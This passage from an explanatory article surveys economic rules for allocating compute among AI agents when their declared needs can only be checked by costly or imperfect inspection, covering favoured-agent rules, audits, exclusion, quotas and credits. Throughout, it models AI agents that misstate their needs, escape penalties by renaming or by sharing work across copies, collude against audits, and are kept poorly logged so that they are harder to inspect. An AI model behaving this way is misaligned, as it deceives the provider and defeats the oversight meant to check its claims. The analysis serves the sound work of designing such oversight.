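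Ben-Porath and colleagues explain the rule by improving a simpler one, assuming for the moment that all inspections cost the same. The provider wants to give the server to the agent with the highest value, but if it believed the declarations, every agent would declare the maximum. Always inspecting the highest declaration prevents this, but it is wasteful when even the highest declared value is below the cost of inspection. In those cases the provider can hand over the server unchecked. If it always hands it to the same agent, it also no longer has to inspect that agent when all the others declare low values, because the agent would have received the server anyway and had no reason to lie. The provider then chooses the best agent to favour and the best threshold for what counts as low. No more complicated rule does better, even one with several rounds of messages or random inspections.

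To find the threshold, suppose agent i is the favoured one, with value tᵢ and inspection cost cᵢ, and the best net value among the others is v. Giving i the server unchecked earns the provider i's average value, E(tᵢ). Comparing i with the others and inspecting the winner earns E max(tᵢ − cᵢ, v). The threshold is the v at which the two are equal. If we write it as tᵢ* − cᵢ, the condition becomes

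E(tᵢ) = E max(tᵢ, tᵢ*) − cᵢ.

The provider should calculate tᵢ* − cᵢ for every agent and favour the one with the highest result, which then serves as the threshold.

### An example with two agents

Suppose the values of two agents, A and B, are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Inspecting A costs 0.02 and inspecting B costs 0.08. The average value is ½, and the average of max(t, t*) is (1 + t*²)/2, so the equation gives t* = √(2c). That is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, or 0.18 and 0.32 net of the inspection costs. The provider therefore favours B, which costs more to inspect. B gets the server unchecked unless A declares more than 0.34, which is 0.32 net of the cost of inspecting A.

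The rule sometimes picks the agent with the lower value. If A's value is 0.30 and B's is 0.05, B gets the server. If A's value is 0.70 and B's is 0.75, the provider inspects A and gives it the server, because B's value is only 0.05 higher and B costs 0.06 more to inspect. The table shows what the provider earns on average under different rules.

| Rule | Provider's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Full information | 0.667 |
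| Favour B, with a threshold of 0.32 | 0.635 |
| Favour A, with a threshold of 0.18 | 0.622 |
| Always inspect the agent with the highest net value | 0.618 |
| Never inspect | 0.500 |

Neither agent can gain by lying. If A's value is below 0.34, it gets nothing by telling the truth. If it declares more than 0.34, either B wins or the provider inspects A, discovers the lie and refuses it. B's declaration matters only if A declares more than 0.34, and then B can't win without an inspection. So honesty is a best response even for an agent that knows the other's declaration. Mechanism designers often require only that honesty be best on average over what the others might declare. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, show that the two requirements are equivalent in this setting, so the provider loses nothing by insisting on the stricter one.

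Ben-Porath and colleagues also add a penalty for lying, in the case where all agents gain the same amount from winning. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 3, as in the running example, the provider needs to carry out only 40% of the inspections the rule requires, the same rate as with a single claimant. Each inspection cost in the formula also shrinks to 40% of its original value, so A now needs to declare only 0.23 to challenge B. If a penalty matters less to one agent than to the others, the cost of inspecting that agent shrinks less, so the provider is more likely to favour that agent.

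### Rewarding agents that are hard to inspect

The provider inspects the favoured agent least, so it saves the most by favouring an agent that is expensive to inspect. Favouring B therefore doesn't mean that the provider trusts it more. The formula also tends to favour agents whose values are higher or more predictable. The favoured agent may still rarely get the resource. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, it does so only slightly more than 1% of the time, because its rival is cheap to inspect and nearly always clears the threshold.

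However, developers partly determine how hard their agents are to inspect. In the example, A wins the server 48% of the time. If A's developer raises A's inspection cost to 0.05 by keeping poorer logs, A wins only 45% of the time, because the provider subtracts the cost from A's declaration. But if the cost rises just above 0.08, the provider favours A instead of B, and A's chance jumps to 58%. B's developer then has the same reason to make B harder to inspect than A. If both kept raising these costs, the provider would eventually stop inspecting and earn 0.5. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that this incentive could leave the principal worse off.

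The provider could commit to favouring the agent with the lowest inspection cost. In the example, this lowers the provider's payoff by only 0.013 and cuts B's chance of winning from 52% to 42%, which gives B's developer a reason to keep better logs. If B's inspection cost then fell to 0.02, the provider would earn 0.649, more than under the original rule. A provider that expects developers to respond this way should probably make the commitment. The formula is the better guide if developers can't control inspection costs, for instance because one agent works with confidential data that few reviewers may see.

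The rule must also change when a wrong grant does damage, as it probably would with permission to write to a payment database. So far, the server has been worth nothing to the provider if no agent got it. If keeping it is worth 0.4, which is above both agents' thresholds, the provider favours neither. It keeps the server unless A declares at least 0.42 or B at least 0.48, in which case it inspects before granting. The provider never favours an agent whose average value is below what the resource is worth unused, so if the average request for write permission would do more harm than good, the provider refuses by default.

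### Learning the value too late

In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) study a provider that learns the winner's value at no cost, but only after the allocation, and can then take away a fixed share of the winner's gain. A compute provider might be in this position if a run's results show whether it was worthwhile.

Suppose the provider can take back 75% of what a liar gains by winning. The liar keeps the other quarter, so an agent with a low value will be honest only if its chance of winning is at least a quarter of the chance it would have by declaring the maximum. The provider therefore has to let weak claimants win sometimes and limit how often the strongest ones do.

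With two agents and evenly spread values, the best rule accepts only declarations between 0.44 and 0.78 and gives the server to the agent that declares more, breaking ties at random. Agents with values outside this range declare the nearest limit. The provider earns 0.650. With three or more agents, the provider should ask each one only whether its value is above two thirds. It shortlists every agent that says yes, adds some of the others at random, and picks the winner from the shortlist at random. If ten agents compete, about a quarter of those that say no join the shortlist. An agent with a value above two thirds then wins 20% of the time, compared with 5% for an agent with a lower value.

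This provider gains nothing from having more than three agents compete for its compute. It earns 0.667 with three agents or three hundred, whereas with full information it would earn 0.75 with three and 0.91 with ten. Adding agents lowers a weak agent's chance of winning honestly, and the provider has to lower the strong agents' chances in the same proportion to keep the weak ones from lying.

In the favoured-agent model, the provider can refuse a liar outright, so it doesn't need to limit the best claimants. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2022) credits Li with a model that covers both cases by combining costly inspections with limited penalties.

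### A fixed number of inspections

A provider may be limited by a fixed team of reviewers rather than by a cost per inspection. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies a principal who has several identical objects to allocate and fewer inspections than objects. It assumes that no agent needs more than one object.

Suppose there are ten servers and four inspections. The provider could give four servers to the agents with the highest declarations, inspect all four agents, and distribute the other six servers by lottery. Nobody would lie, because a lie could help an agent only by putting it in the top four, where it would certainly be inspected. Agents would strictly prefer honesty, since it gives them a chance in the lottery. The provider can therefore give out more than four servers on merit without making lying worthwhile.

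The best rule uses two cutoffs. An agent gets a server on merit if its declaration is above the lower cutoff and among the four highest, or above the higher cutoff and among the ten highest. The provider inspects four of these winners at random, or all of them if there are four or fewer, and distributes the remaining servers by lottery. If eight agents win on merit, a liar among them escapes inspection half the time. The cutoffs must leave enough servers for the lottery, on average, that an agent with a low value does as well in the lottery as it would by lying.

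Honesty here depends on what the agents know about each other. If an agent with a low value learned that more than ten others were above the higher cutoff, it would know that no servers would be left for the lottery, and it would lie. The provider should therefore keep declarations secret until every agent has submitted one. That may be difficult if the agents share a message channel or belong to the same developer.

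### When the provider doesn't know the odds

All these thresholds depend on how the agents' values are distributed, which the provider may not know for a new kind of task. Bayrak and colleagues look for rules that maximize the provider's average payoff in the worst case. Favoured-agent rules still achieve this, but how the provider should choose the agent and the threshold depends on what it knows:

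- If it knows only the range of each agent's possible values, it should favour the agent with the highest minimum and use that minimum as the threshold.
- If it also knows a range for each agent's average value, it should favour the agent with the highest guaranteed average. The threshold is then the highest value that this agent could possibly have.
- If it knows in addition that the agents' values are independent, it should favour the same agent but lower the threshold to the guaranteed average.

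In the two-agent example, suppose the provider knows that both averages are at least 0.5. If it does not assume that the agents' values are independent, the threshold is 1. Neither agent's net value can exceed that, so the provider never inspects. If it does assume independence, the threshold is 0.5. The agents tie to be favoured, and if the provider favours A, B must declare more than 0.58 to challenge A. If values are in fact evenly spread, the provider then earns 0.607, which is 0.028 less than if it had known the distribution.

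Under these rules, the choice of favoured agent and the threshold no longer depend on inspection costs. An agent therefore can't become the favoured one by making itself harder to inspect. Doing so only lowers its net value, so the rules remove the reward for keeping poor logs.

### Controlling what the agents know

Developers can also influence how much an agent learns about its own task before it makes a request. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) assumes that an inspection reveals only what the agent knows. Suppose one agent wants a server that the provider could otherwise put to a use worth 0.6. The server's value to the agent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an inspection costs 0.05. If the agent knows the exact value, it gets the server only when that value is at least 0.65, which happens 35% of the time.

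Suppose the developer instead lets the agent learn its exact value only if it is below 0.3. Otherwise, the agent knows only that its value is between 0.3 and 1, with an average of 0.65. That average is just high enough for the provider to inspect and grant. The agent now gets the server 70% of the time, while the provider's gain over its other use falls from 0.06 to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that with one agent, the information that is best for the agent is always among the worst for the provider. This need not be true with several agents.

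The provider does best when the agent knows as much as possible, so it has a reason to require agents to take measurements before making a request. If the provider knows only the agents' average values and can't tell what they have learned, it guarantees itself the highest payoff by giving the server to the agent with the highest average, without inspecting anyone.

### When all the agents choose the worst outcome

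*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) drops the usual assumption that indifferent agents tell the truth. In its model, each agent in a large population declares a type and receives the payment for that type, as applicants for social benefits do. The provider commits to an inspection probability for each declaration, and the agents then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the provider.

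In their two-type example, half the agents are of each type. An agent gains 1 from a low declaration and 2 from a high one, but a low-type agent loses 4 if an inspection exposes a false high claim. If the provider inspects high declarations with probability p, the expected payoff from lying is 2 − 4p, which equals the payoff from honesty at p = 25%. At exactly 25%, all the low-type agents may lie, leaving the provider with 0.25, but just above 25% they all tell the truth and it gets almost 1.875. There is no best rule, because the provider can always do slightly better by moving closer to 25% from above. In the running example, the provider's payoff jumps in the same way at an inspection rate of 40%.

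With more than two types, every agent below some cutoff claims whichever type is most profitable to imitate, and every agent above it is honest. Das and colleagues use this pattern to find a nearly optimal rule by trying each combination of cutoff and imitated type. This takes time proportional to the square of the number of types, so 100 types give about 10,000 candidate rules. If the provider doesn't know the mix of types and the mix changes every round, a learning algorithm can try the candidates and gradually favour those that have performed well. Its average shortfall per round relative to the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero.

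With an adaptive policy, a provider sets the inspection probabilities after seeing all the declarations. Das and colleagues prove that a fixed rule can get as close to the best possible payoff as any adaptive policy if each inspection has a cost and penalties don't rise faster, in proportion, than payments.

When the provider has an inspection budget instead, it needs enough capacity to handle many false claims at once. In the two-type example, the honest outcome requires inspecting just over 12.5% of all agents, since only half of them make high declarations. But if the budget covers no more than 25%, every policy has an equilibrium in which all the agents claim the high type. Similarly, the 40% rule in the running example uses 12 inspections per 100 agents when everyone is honest, but a provider that must approve whatever it doesn't inspect needs capacity for 40. This spare capacity matters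 more for AI agents than for human applicants if many of the agents are copies of one model, because an update could make them all start exaggerating at once.

### From one server to divisible compute

The favoured-agent rule extends to several identical servers if no agent wants more than one. Erlanson and Kleiner report that Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman later solved this case for a constant inspection cost, with one favoured agent per object. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk say that extending their own model is mechanical if every agent demands the same amount. A provider could therefore divide a cluster into equal slots and assign each a default holder.

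The rule also works for compute that can be split in any proportion if an agent with half the server produces exactly half the value it would with the whole server. Splitting then has no advantage over a lottery in which each agent's chance of winning equals its share. The lottery may also require fewer inspections, because the provider has to inspect only the winner.

But the last tokens or gigabytes usually add less value than the first, and then a favoured-agent rule can be badly wrong. Suppose that in the two-agent example, either agent gets 80% of the full value from half the server. An even split without inspection yields 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.8 on average, more than the provider could get by giving the whole server to one agent, even with full information. Favoured-agent rules are therefore better suited to things that agents can't usefully share, such as an exclusive reservation or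 a job that needs a whole machine.

Dividing compute among agents that want different amounts is harder still, because each agent can misstate both how much it needs and how valuable its task is. In Ahmadzadeh's model, the provider chooses how much to grant, but only one agent asks at a time. The models in this section have several claimants, but each claimant either wins a standard unit or receives a fixed payment for its declared type. None of these models covers how a provider should divide 64 gigabytes between an agent that declares 16 and one that declares 60.

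## What changes when the same agents ask repeatedly?

So far, the penalty of 3 has come from outside the game. A provider that deals with the same agents repeatedly can create a penalty itself by refusing a liar's later requests.

### Future grants as the penalty

In the running example, an honest agent has high need in 30% of rounds and gains 2 each time, so it expects to gain 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 per round. Suppose it values each round at 5/6 of the one before, perhaps because its project has a one-in-six chance of ending after every round. All future rounds are then worth 5/6 + (5/6)² + … = 5 times as much as one round now. An agent permanently excluded from large grants therefore loses 0.6 × 5 = 3. This equals the penalty assumed so far, so inspecting 40% of requests still deters lying.

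The more an agent expects to gain from future rounds, the less often the provider has to inspect its requests. If n rounds remain and the agent values them all equally, an excluded agent loses 0.6n, and the provider has to inspect a share 2/(2 + 0.6n) of its requests.

| Rounds left after this one | Loss from exclusion | Inspection rate that deters lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 77% |
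| 5 | 3 | 40% |
| 20 | 12 | 14% |
| 100 | 60 | 3% |

A provider that follows this schedule inspects an honest agent about 3.6 times in 100 rounds, compared with 12 times at a constant rate of 40%. In 1,000 rounds it inspects about 5.9 times. Many of these inspections come near the end, when the agent has little left to lose.

Exclusion can also hurt the provider, because an excluded agent still has genuine needs, and serving them would earn up to 1.8 a round. The provider loses little if other agents are waiting for the same compute. Otherwise it will be tempted to lift the exclusion. A shorter exclusion may be easier to enforce, and an agent that discounts each round by only 1% already loses about 3.5 over six rounds without large grants.

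### Short-lived, copied and renamed agents

Many AI agents exist for a single task, which puts them in the top row of the table. The threat of exclusion does not deter them, so the provider would have to inspect every request. The developer usually outlasts the agent, but the threat affects the developer only if the exclusion also covers its later agents.

A developer that runs a hundred copies of an agent can send the next task to another copy, so it loses almost nothing if only the guilty copy is excluded. It would lose about 300 if all hundred were excluded, and inspecting fewer than 1% of requests would then be enough to deter false declarations. But one faulty copy, or one wrong inspection, would also exclude the other ninety-nine.

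Exclusion also fails if the agent can return under a new name. The penalty can't be larger than what the agent loses by changing its identity, which may be nothing. Inspecting newcomers more closely doesn't solve this, because a renamed agent still gets its 2 whenever its need is high. The provider has to withhold something from newcomers. If it refuses all newcomers, including honest ones, large grants for their first four rounds, the agent in the example loses about 1.55 by taking a new name, and an inspection rate of 56% deters lying.

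Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem for online communities in their 2001 paper "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms". One remedy they considered was an identity that each person can obtain only once. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is probably a single record tied to a verified owner or payment account and shared by all of that owner's agents.

### Reputation, and what a refusal hides

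The standard theory of reputation goes back to David Kreps and Robert Wilson, who in 1982 took up a puzzle about a chain store. The store has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market. In the last town the store has no future rivals to scare, so it won't fight, and the rival enters. The rival in the second-last town knows this and enters too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

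Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store is of a kind that always fights. An ordinary store then fights early rivals so that others will mistake it for that kind, and rivals stay away until the end is near. A provider that can't commit to inspections could benefit in the same way. If developers think it may be running a fixed inspection program, it has a reason to keep inspecting, because they would go back to making false claims if they saw it lapse. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later showed that a patient player with such a reputation can, under fairly general conditions, earn almost as much as it would with commitment. In the running example, the provider would earn nearly 1.68 per round instead of 1.4.

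An agent's reputation for honesty is harder to establish. Suppose the provider can't inspect requests, but the results of a run later show whether the agent needed the large grant. The provider believes that an agent is either always honest or always claims high need. If h is the chance that it is honest, a claim of high need is genuine with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7(1 − h)). The provider refuses the request when h is below about 36%, because this probability is then below the break-even point of 0.4.

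A refused request produces no results, so the provider never finds out whether it was genuine. An honest agent with a bad reputation therefore can't repair it while its requests are being refused. The provider could grant a few doubtful requests as experiments, accepting the expected loss in exchange for information. It can also count how often each agent claims high need, whether or not it grants the requests. An honest agent claims high need in about 30 rounds out of 100, so an agent that claims it in 60 is almost certainly overstating.

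### A limit on claims

The provider can limit how often an agent may claim high need. Suppose the limit is 30 claims in 100 rounds, and the provider grants every claim without inspection. If the agent even slightly prefers to use its claims when its need is high, it has a reason to avoid false claims, because making one now may leave it with too few later.

The quota won't fit perfectly, because the number of high-need rounds varies. If there are 35, five genuine needs go unmet. If there are 25, the agent has five claims left over and uses them on low-need rounds at the end. These errors matter less over longer periods:

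| Rounds | Claims allowed | False claims on average | Provider's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 5.8 | 1.74 |

Beyond about 230 rounds, the quota earns the provider more than the 1.68 from its best one-round inspection rule, and it never inspects anything.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general version in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005). They link many independent copies of the same decision and require each agent to report each type as often as its known probability predicts. The planner then acts as if the reports were true. With many decisions, an agent's actual needs will nearly match its quota, so it seldom has to lie. If the planner's target is efficient, the agent also can't gain by swapping its reports on two decisions, because it would get the favourable outcome on the decision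 where that matters less. As the number of decisions grows, every equilibrium approaches the target payoffs. Jackson and Sonnenschein credit Townsend with an early version from 1982, which limited how often a person could claim a low income.

With three or more types, agents may lie more often than the quota forces them to. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) give an example in which an agent must report A, B and C once each, but its true types are A, A and B. It could report A, C, B and lie only once. But if being treated as a C is terrible for an A, the agent prefers to report A, B, C and lie twice. They correct the original proof to allow for this and show that the share of lies still approaches zero. With only two types, high and low need, the original statement holds.

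The quota can fail in the running example because the agent gains 2 from a grant whether or not it needs the resources. It has no reason to save its claims, and if it discounts the future, it will use all 30 in the first 30 rounds. Only 30% of those claims would be genuine, and the provider would lose an average of 0.3 per round over the whole period. A quota therefore suits agents that gain more from a grant when they need it, such as those trained only to finish their tasks, and that are patient enough to wait. A shorter quota period requires less patience but leads to more errors.

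### Credits in place of claims

If each large grant cost one credit, a budget of 30 credits would be the same as the quota. An artificial currency is more flexible because the price can rise when compute is scarce. *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, by Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, shows how to convert any payment rule for a single allocation into a rule for repeated allocations that uses no money. Agents' gains from misreporting shrink over time, and so does the loss in performance.

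According to *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), the planner estimates how much money each agent would have spent over the whole period and gives it about that much currency at the start. Agents then bid in every round, and winners pay from their budgets. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which the planner ignores an agent's bids once the agent's balance falls below the most it could be charged.

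*To Spend or to Gain* (2024) criticises the conversion method as complex and dependent on knowing exactly how every agent's values are distributed. The three researchers who proposed that method avoid this requirement in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (2019), and *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) extends their approach to resources that an agent may occupy for several rounds. These schemes guarantee each agent a share of what it could ideally get, but they don't ensure that the resource goes to the agent that values it most.

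### Audits without prior knowledge

Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, ask whether occasional audits can replace that knowledge. In their model, a provider has one server to give out in each of T rounds. Each of K agents learns what the server is worth to it in that round, from 0 to 1, and reports a value. The agents know how one another's values are distributed, but the provider doesn't. The provider gives the server to one agent, can't charge for it or take it back, and may then audit the winner to learn its true value, but not the losers'. The provider commits to a rule that should keep both the number of audits and the regret low. Regret is the total value lost compared with always serving the agent that values the server most.

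Dai and colleagues start with a simple rule. The highest report wins, and the provider audits the winner with a fixed probability p and permanently excludes any winner it catches lying. A lie gains an agent at most 1, so honesty is better whenever p times the agent's expected future gains is at least 1. Agents with smaller expected future gains may still lie. With K agents and T rounds, the rule needs pT audits on average and keeps regret below K(K − 1)/p. For five agents and 10,000 rounds, auditing a tenth of the winners takes about 1,000 audits and limits regret to 200, while auditing a hundredth takes about 100 audits but allows regret of up to 2,000.

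It is more efficient to audit agents less often when they have more to lose. If an agent expects to gain 0.2 a round, it would lose 200 if excluded with 1,000 rounds left, so an audit probability of 0.5% is enough. With 50 rounds left, the probability must be 10%, and with five or fewer it must be 100%. As in the running example, the total number of audits then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Some agents still lie near the end, but each can do so only once because the provider is certain to audit and exclude it.

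The provider doesn't know what agents expect to gain, so it estimates this from how often each one has won. Agents could manipulate the estimate, so the provider asks all of them whether it is badly wrong. If the estimate is too high, the provider will audit the winner too rarely, which gives the winner's rivals a reason to object. If it is too low, the provider will audit the winner too often, and the winner has a reason to object. After an objection, the provider keeps estimating and meanwhile audits every win by the agent whose estimate is disputed.

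Dai and colleagues prove that this rule, AdaAudit, has an equilibrium with regret at most K², however many rounds there are. The number of audits grows no faster than K³ log T/c, where at least one agent always values the server at c or more. Other equilibria may be worse.

The formula's constants are large. With five similar agents and c = 0.5, the audit probability is 1,040 divided by the number of rounds left, so the provider audits every winner in the last 1,040 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that comes to about 3,400 audits, not counting those needed for estimation. The advantage appears over a million rounds, where about 8,200 audits keep regret below 25. With the same number of audits, the fixed-probability rule would guarantee only that regret stays below about 2,400.

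The provider still needs some audits. Dai and colleagues show that if the average number of audits stays below a certain constant, regret can grow at least as fast as √(T/log T), even if the provider knows how values are distributed.

AdaAudit also tolerates some imperfect audits. If winners can inflate the audit result by up to a fixed amount, every agent overstates its value by that amount, which leaves the ranking and the bounds unchanged. Random errors are more harmful because one error can permanently exclude an honest agent. Regret still grows only about as fast as √T if the error rate is at most 1/√T, which is 1% over 10,000 rounds and 0.1% over a million.

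### When each agent asks only once

Exclusion, quotas and credits work only when agents return. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, study a provider that visits each agent once and divides a limited stock among them as it goes. The provider knows how needs are distributed but can't inspect agents or charge them. Agents have a reason not to exaggerate their needs because a surplus hurts them. Each unit up to an agent's need adds 1 to its payoff, and each unit beyond that subtracts α.

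Salamat and colleagues prove that every truthful rule without randomness works like a menu. The provider chooses which grant sizes to offer, and each agent gets the one it likes best. If the menu offers v and u but nothing in between, agents switch from v to u at a need of (v + αu)/(1 + α). With sizes of 16 and 64 gigabytes and α = 1, they switch at 40 gigabytes. An agent that needs 45 gets 64, because a surplus of 19 hurts it less than a shortfall of 29.

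The simplest menu offers any amount up to a cap. Suppose the provider has 64 gigabytes and sets a cap of 40. An agent that declares 60 gets 40, which leaves enough for a later agent that needs 16. In the model, the provider tries to keep every agent's fill rate, the share of its need that is met, from falling too low. With two agents, a cap on the first is the best truthful rule if α is small enough. When α is large, a menu with a gap can do better. In one example with α = 10, such a menu scores 0.37, while the best cap scores 0.35.

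Salamat and colleagues also simulated 1,440 scenarios with three agents each. When stock covered 40% of expected demand and the provider used a rule designed for honest agents, strategic reporting made the provider's result 36.4% worse on average than honest reporting. The gap was smaller when stock was very scarce or plentiful, because agents then had less to gain by exaggerating. The best truthful rule recovered part of the loss. At α = 0.1, it improved the result by 12.0% on average when needs varied little and by 7.9% when they varied a lot.

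Extra memory rarely hurts an AI agent unless someone charges for it. Under a cap, agents still have no reason to exaggerate their needs if the surplus is useless to them, but they will all ask for the maximum if it speeds up their runs.

### When needs change

A quota works well only if the provider has accurately estimated how often the agent's need is high. If the share of high-need rounds rises from 30% to 50%, a quota of 30 leaves about 20 genuine needs unmet in every 100 rounds, and the provider earns 1.8 per round instead of a possible 3. If the share falls to 10%, the agent has about 20 claims to spare. If it uses them, the provider loses 0.2 per round and would do better to refuse every claim. Raising the quota whenever an agent asks would mean trusting its declarations again, so the provider should inspect a random sample of claims and adjust the quota to what it finds.

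Saved credits can help an agent through a busy week, but not through a lasting increase in its needs, because its starting budget reflects its earlier needs. Exclusion adapts better, but not perfectly. If high need falls to 10% of rounds, the agent from the first example loses only 1 instead of 3 when it is excluded from future grants, so the provider must inspect 67% of requests. AdaAudit assumes that the distributions never change and keeps an accepted estimate until it next excludes an agent, so in practice a provider would have to restart the estimates from time to time.

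Under a cap, a change in needs doesn't give agents a reason to lie, because honesty depends only on how they value a surplus. The change may, however, leave the cap too high or too low.

### When copies work together

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the most any member of a coalition can gain by colluding approaches zero as the number of linked decisions grows. Copies that share their quotas can help the provider. Ten copies with 30 claims each behave like one agent with 300 claims in 1,000 rounds, so their good and bad luck evens out and the provider's payoff rises from 1.62 to 1.74 per round. But as with equal credit budgets, a developer can gain by registering idle copies. Ten more would bring another 300 claims, so the provider should base the quota on the owner's actual workload, not on its number of agents.

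The credits in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) can't be transferred, but a developer can get around this by sending the task to whichever copy of its agent still has credits. A developer can evade a cap on each request just as easily, by splitting one large job between two copies.

Collusion is a more serious problem for AdaAudit. Dai and colleagues show that no agent gains by deviating alone, but they don't consider groups. If one copy's estimate is too high, the other copies have no reason to object, and the provider audits it too rarely. Their regret bound also relies on the provider excluding each agent at most once, so a copy that returns under a new name can do the same damage again. A provider could group agents by owner and count only objections from other owners. If all the agents belong to one owner, nobody is left to object, and the provider has to choose its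 audit rate on its own.

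## What if the agent does not know its need, or the inspection is wrong?

Most of the rules so far assume that an agent knows its own need and that an inspection reveals it. Experiments with coding agents suggest that agents don't know how many tokens they need. It is also doubtful that an inspection reveals the need whenever the reviewer has to judge a task without having done it.

### How well agents predict their own token use

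In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models work on 500 real software problems, four times each. In separate sessions, the same agents estimated how many tokens each problem would take, three times per problem. While estimating, they could explore the code and run its tests but not fix anything, and their instructions included a worked example.

The estimates followed actual use only loosely. The highest correlation was 0.39, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Every model underestimated its use, especially the tokens it would read. Two models that could do the exercise without the worked example underestimated by even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example did not cause the underestimation. Estimating cost GPT-5.2 less than 6% as much as the task itself, but it cost Claude Sonnet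 3.7 and Sonnet 4 more than twice as much as the task.

Agents have difficulty predicting their needs partly because token use varies between runs of the same task. Across the four runs on a problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases runs differed by a factor of 30. Even an agent that understood its task perfectly could declare only an average or a range.

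Newer models have since replaced all eight. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested later ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these three ran at low reasoning settings and also have successors. The estimates that agents made before starting on software problems had errors 12% to 22% smaller than guessing the median of past tasks every time. The agents also gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time, but in a test on repeated tasks, only 53% of the outcomes fell within them.

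TokenCast is a statistical model that forecasts token use from the log of a run, without querying a language model. It does no better than the best alternatives before a run starts, but much better once the run is under way. When GPT-5.4 worked on the software problems, TokenCast's forecasts of the remaining token use were off by 80,000 tokens on average, compared with 126,000 for the agent's own forecasts and 130,000 for the median guess. A provider with access to the logs may therefore be able to predict an agent's future token use better than the agent can. But TokenCast needs similar runs to learn from. On unfamiliar types of task, its error was 47% larger than the agent's own, and it became 15% smaller after training on 20 tasks of the new type.

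The agents in these studies had nothing to gain from a high estimate, so the results don't show what agents would declare if a higher estimate got them more tokens. The results do show that honest declarations are often wrong, and usually too low, whereas the theory deals with declarations that are too high.

Inspecting requests can't correct an agent that asks for too little. Suppose that in the running example one high-need agent in five sincerely declares low need. Under the 40% rule, the provider's payoff drops from 1.68 to 1.34, because these agents never ask for the large grant. Of every 100 agents, 76 don't ask for it, and only 6 of those have high need. Inspecting the agents that don't ask therefore isn't worthwhile, since each inspection gains 0.47 on average and costs 1. It is better to let an agent ask again when it discovers its mistake, as the migration agent did after forty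 minutes.

### Mistakes take the place of lies

Now suppose that 10% of low-need agents sincerely but wrongly claim high need. If the provider can't commit, false claims still make up a quarter of requests, because that share depends only on the provider's own costs. Out of every 100 agents, 30 correctly claim high need and 10 falsely claim it. Seven of those ten are now mistaken, so only three lie, and the provider still earns 1.4.

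This continues until one low-need agent in seven is mistaken. Beyond that, mistakes alone make up more than a quarter of requests, so the provider inspects every request and nobody lies. If one low-need agent in five is mistaken, for instance, the provider earns 1.36.

Mistakes hurt a committed provider sooner. Its 40% rule stops lies but not mistakes, and each mistaken claim lowers its payoff by 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 on average. If 10% of low-need agents are mistaken, the provider earns 1.48 instead of 1.68, and its gain from commitment drops from 0.28 to 0.08. The gain falls to zero when one in seven low-need agents is mistaken.

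Many agents will be unsure of their needs rather than firmly mistaken. The 40% rule gives these agents no reason to be careful or to measure their tasks first. It makes the average payoff from a false claim exactly zero, so an agent gains by asking if there is any chance that its need is high.

The provider can change this by inspecting more often. At an inspection rate of 57%, an agent loses 0.85 on average by making a false claim, so it asks only if it thinks the chance that its need is high is above about 30%. The provider also begins to gain from such requests at roughly that threshold. An agent at the threshold would give up as much as 0.6 in payoff to find out its need before asking. If all the agents knew their needs, the extra inspections would lower the provider's payoff by only 0.05.

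### When the inspection is wrong

Reviewers make mistakes too. In Bai and colleagues' study, experts had estimated how long a developer would need to solve each problem. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The experts were estimating human time rather than tokens, but a reviewer who guesses an agent's need from a task description would face much the same difficulty.

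Suppose an inspection catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. To catch false claims as often as before, the provider must inspect 0.4/0.8 = 50% of requests. It also refuses 5% of genuine requests, so under commitment it earns 0.3 × (6 − 0.5 − 0.05 × 6) = 1.56, down from 1.68. Without commitment, it earns only 0.93. An inspection now saves less and sometimes blocks a genuine request, so inspecting is worthwhile only when at least 42% of requests are false.

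| False claims caught | True claims flagged | Inspection rate that deters lying | Payoff with commitment | Payoff without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40% | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 10% | 40% | 1.61 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 10% | 50% | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| 60% | 10% | 67% | 1.48 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 10% | 100% | 1.32 | 0 |

If inspections catch fewer than 40% of false claims, even inspecting every request won't deter lying at a penalty of 3.

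If a committed provider's rule works and all the agents know their needs, no low-need agent asks, so every request that an inspection flags as false is genuine. The provider must still punish agents it knows to be honest, because low-need agents would start lying if it stopped. This makes its promise harder to keep than with perfect inspections, where it only has to keep running checks that find nothing.

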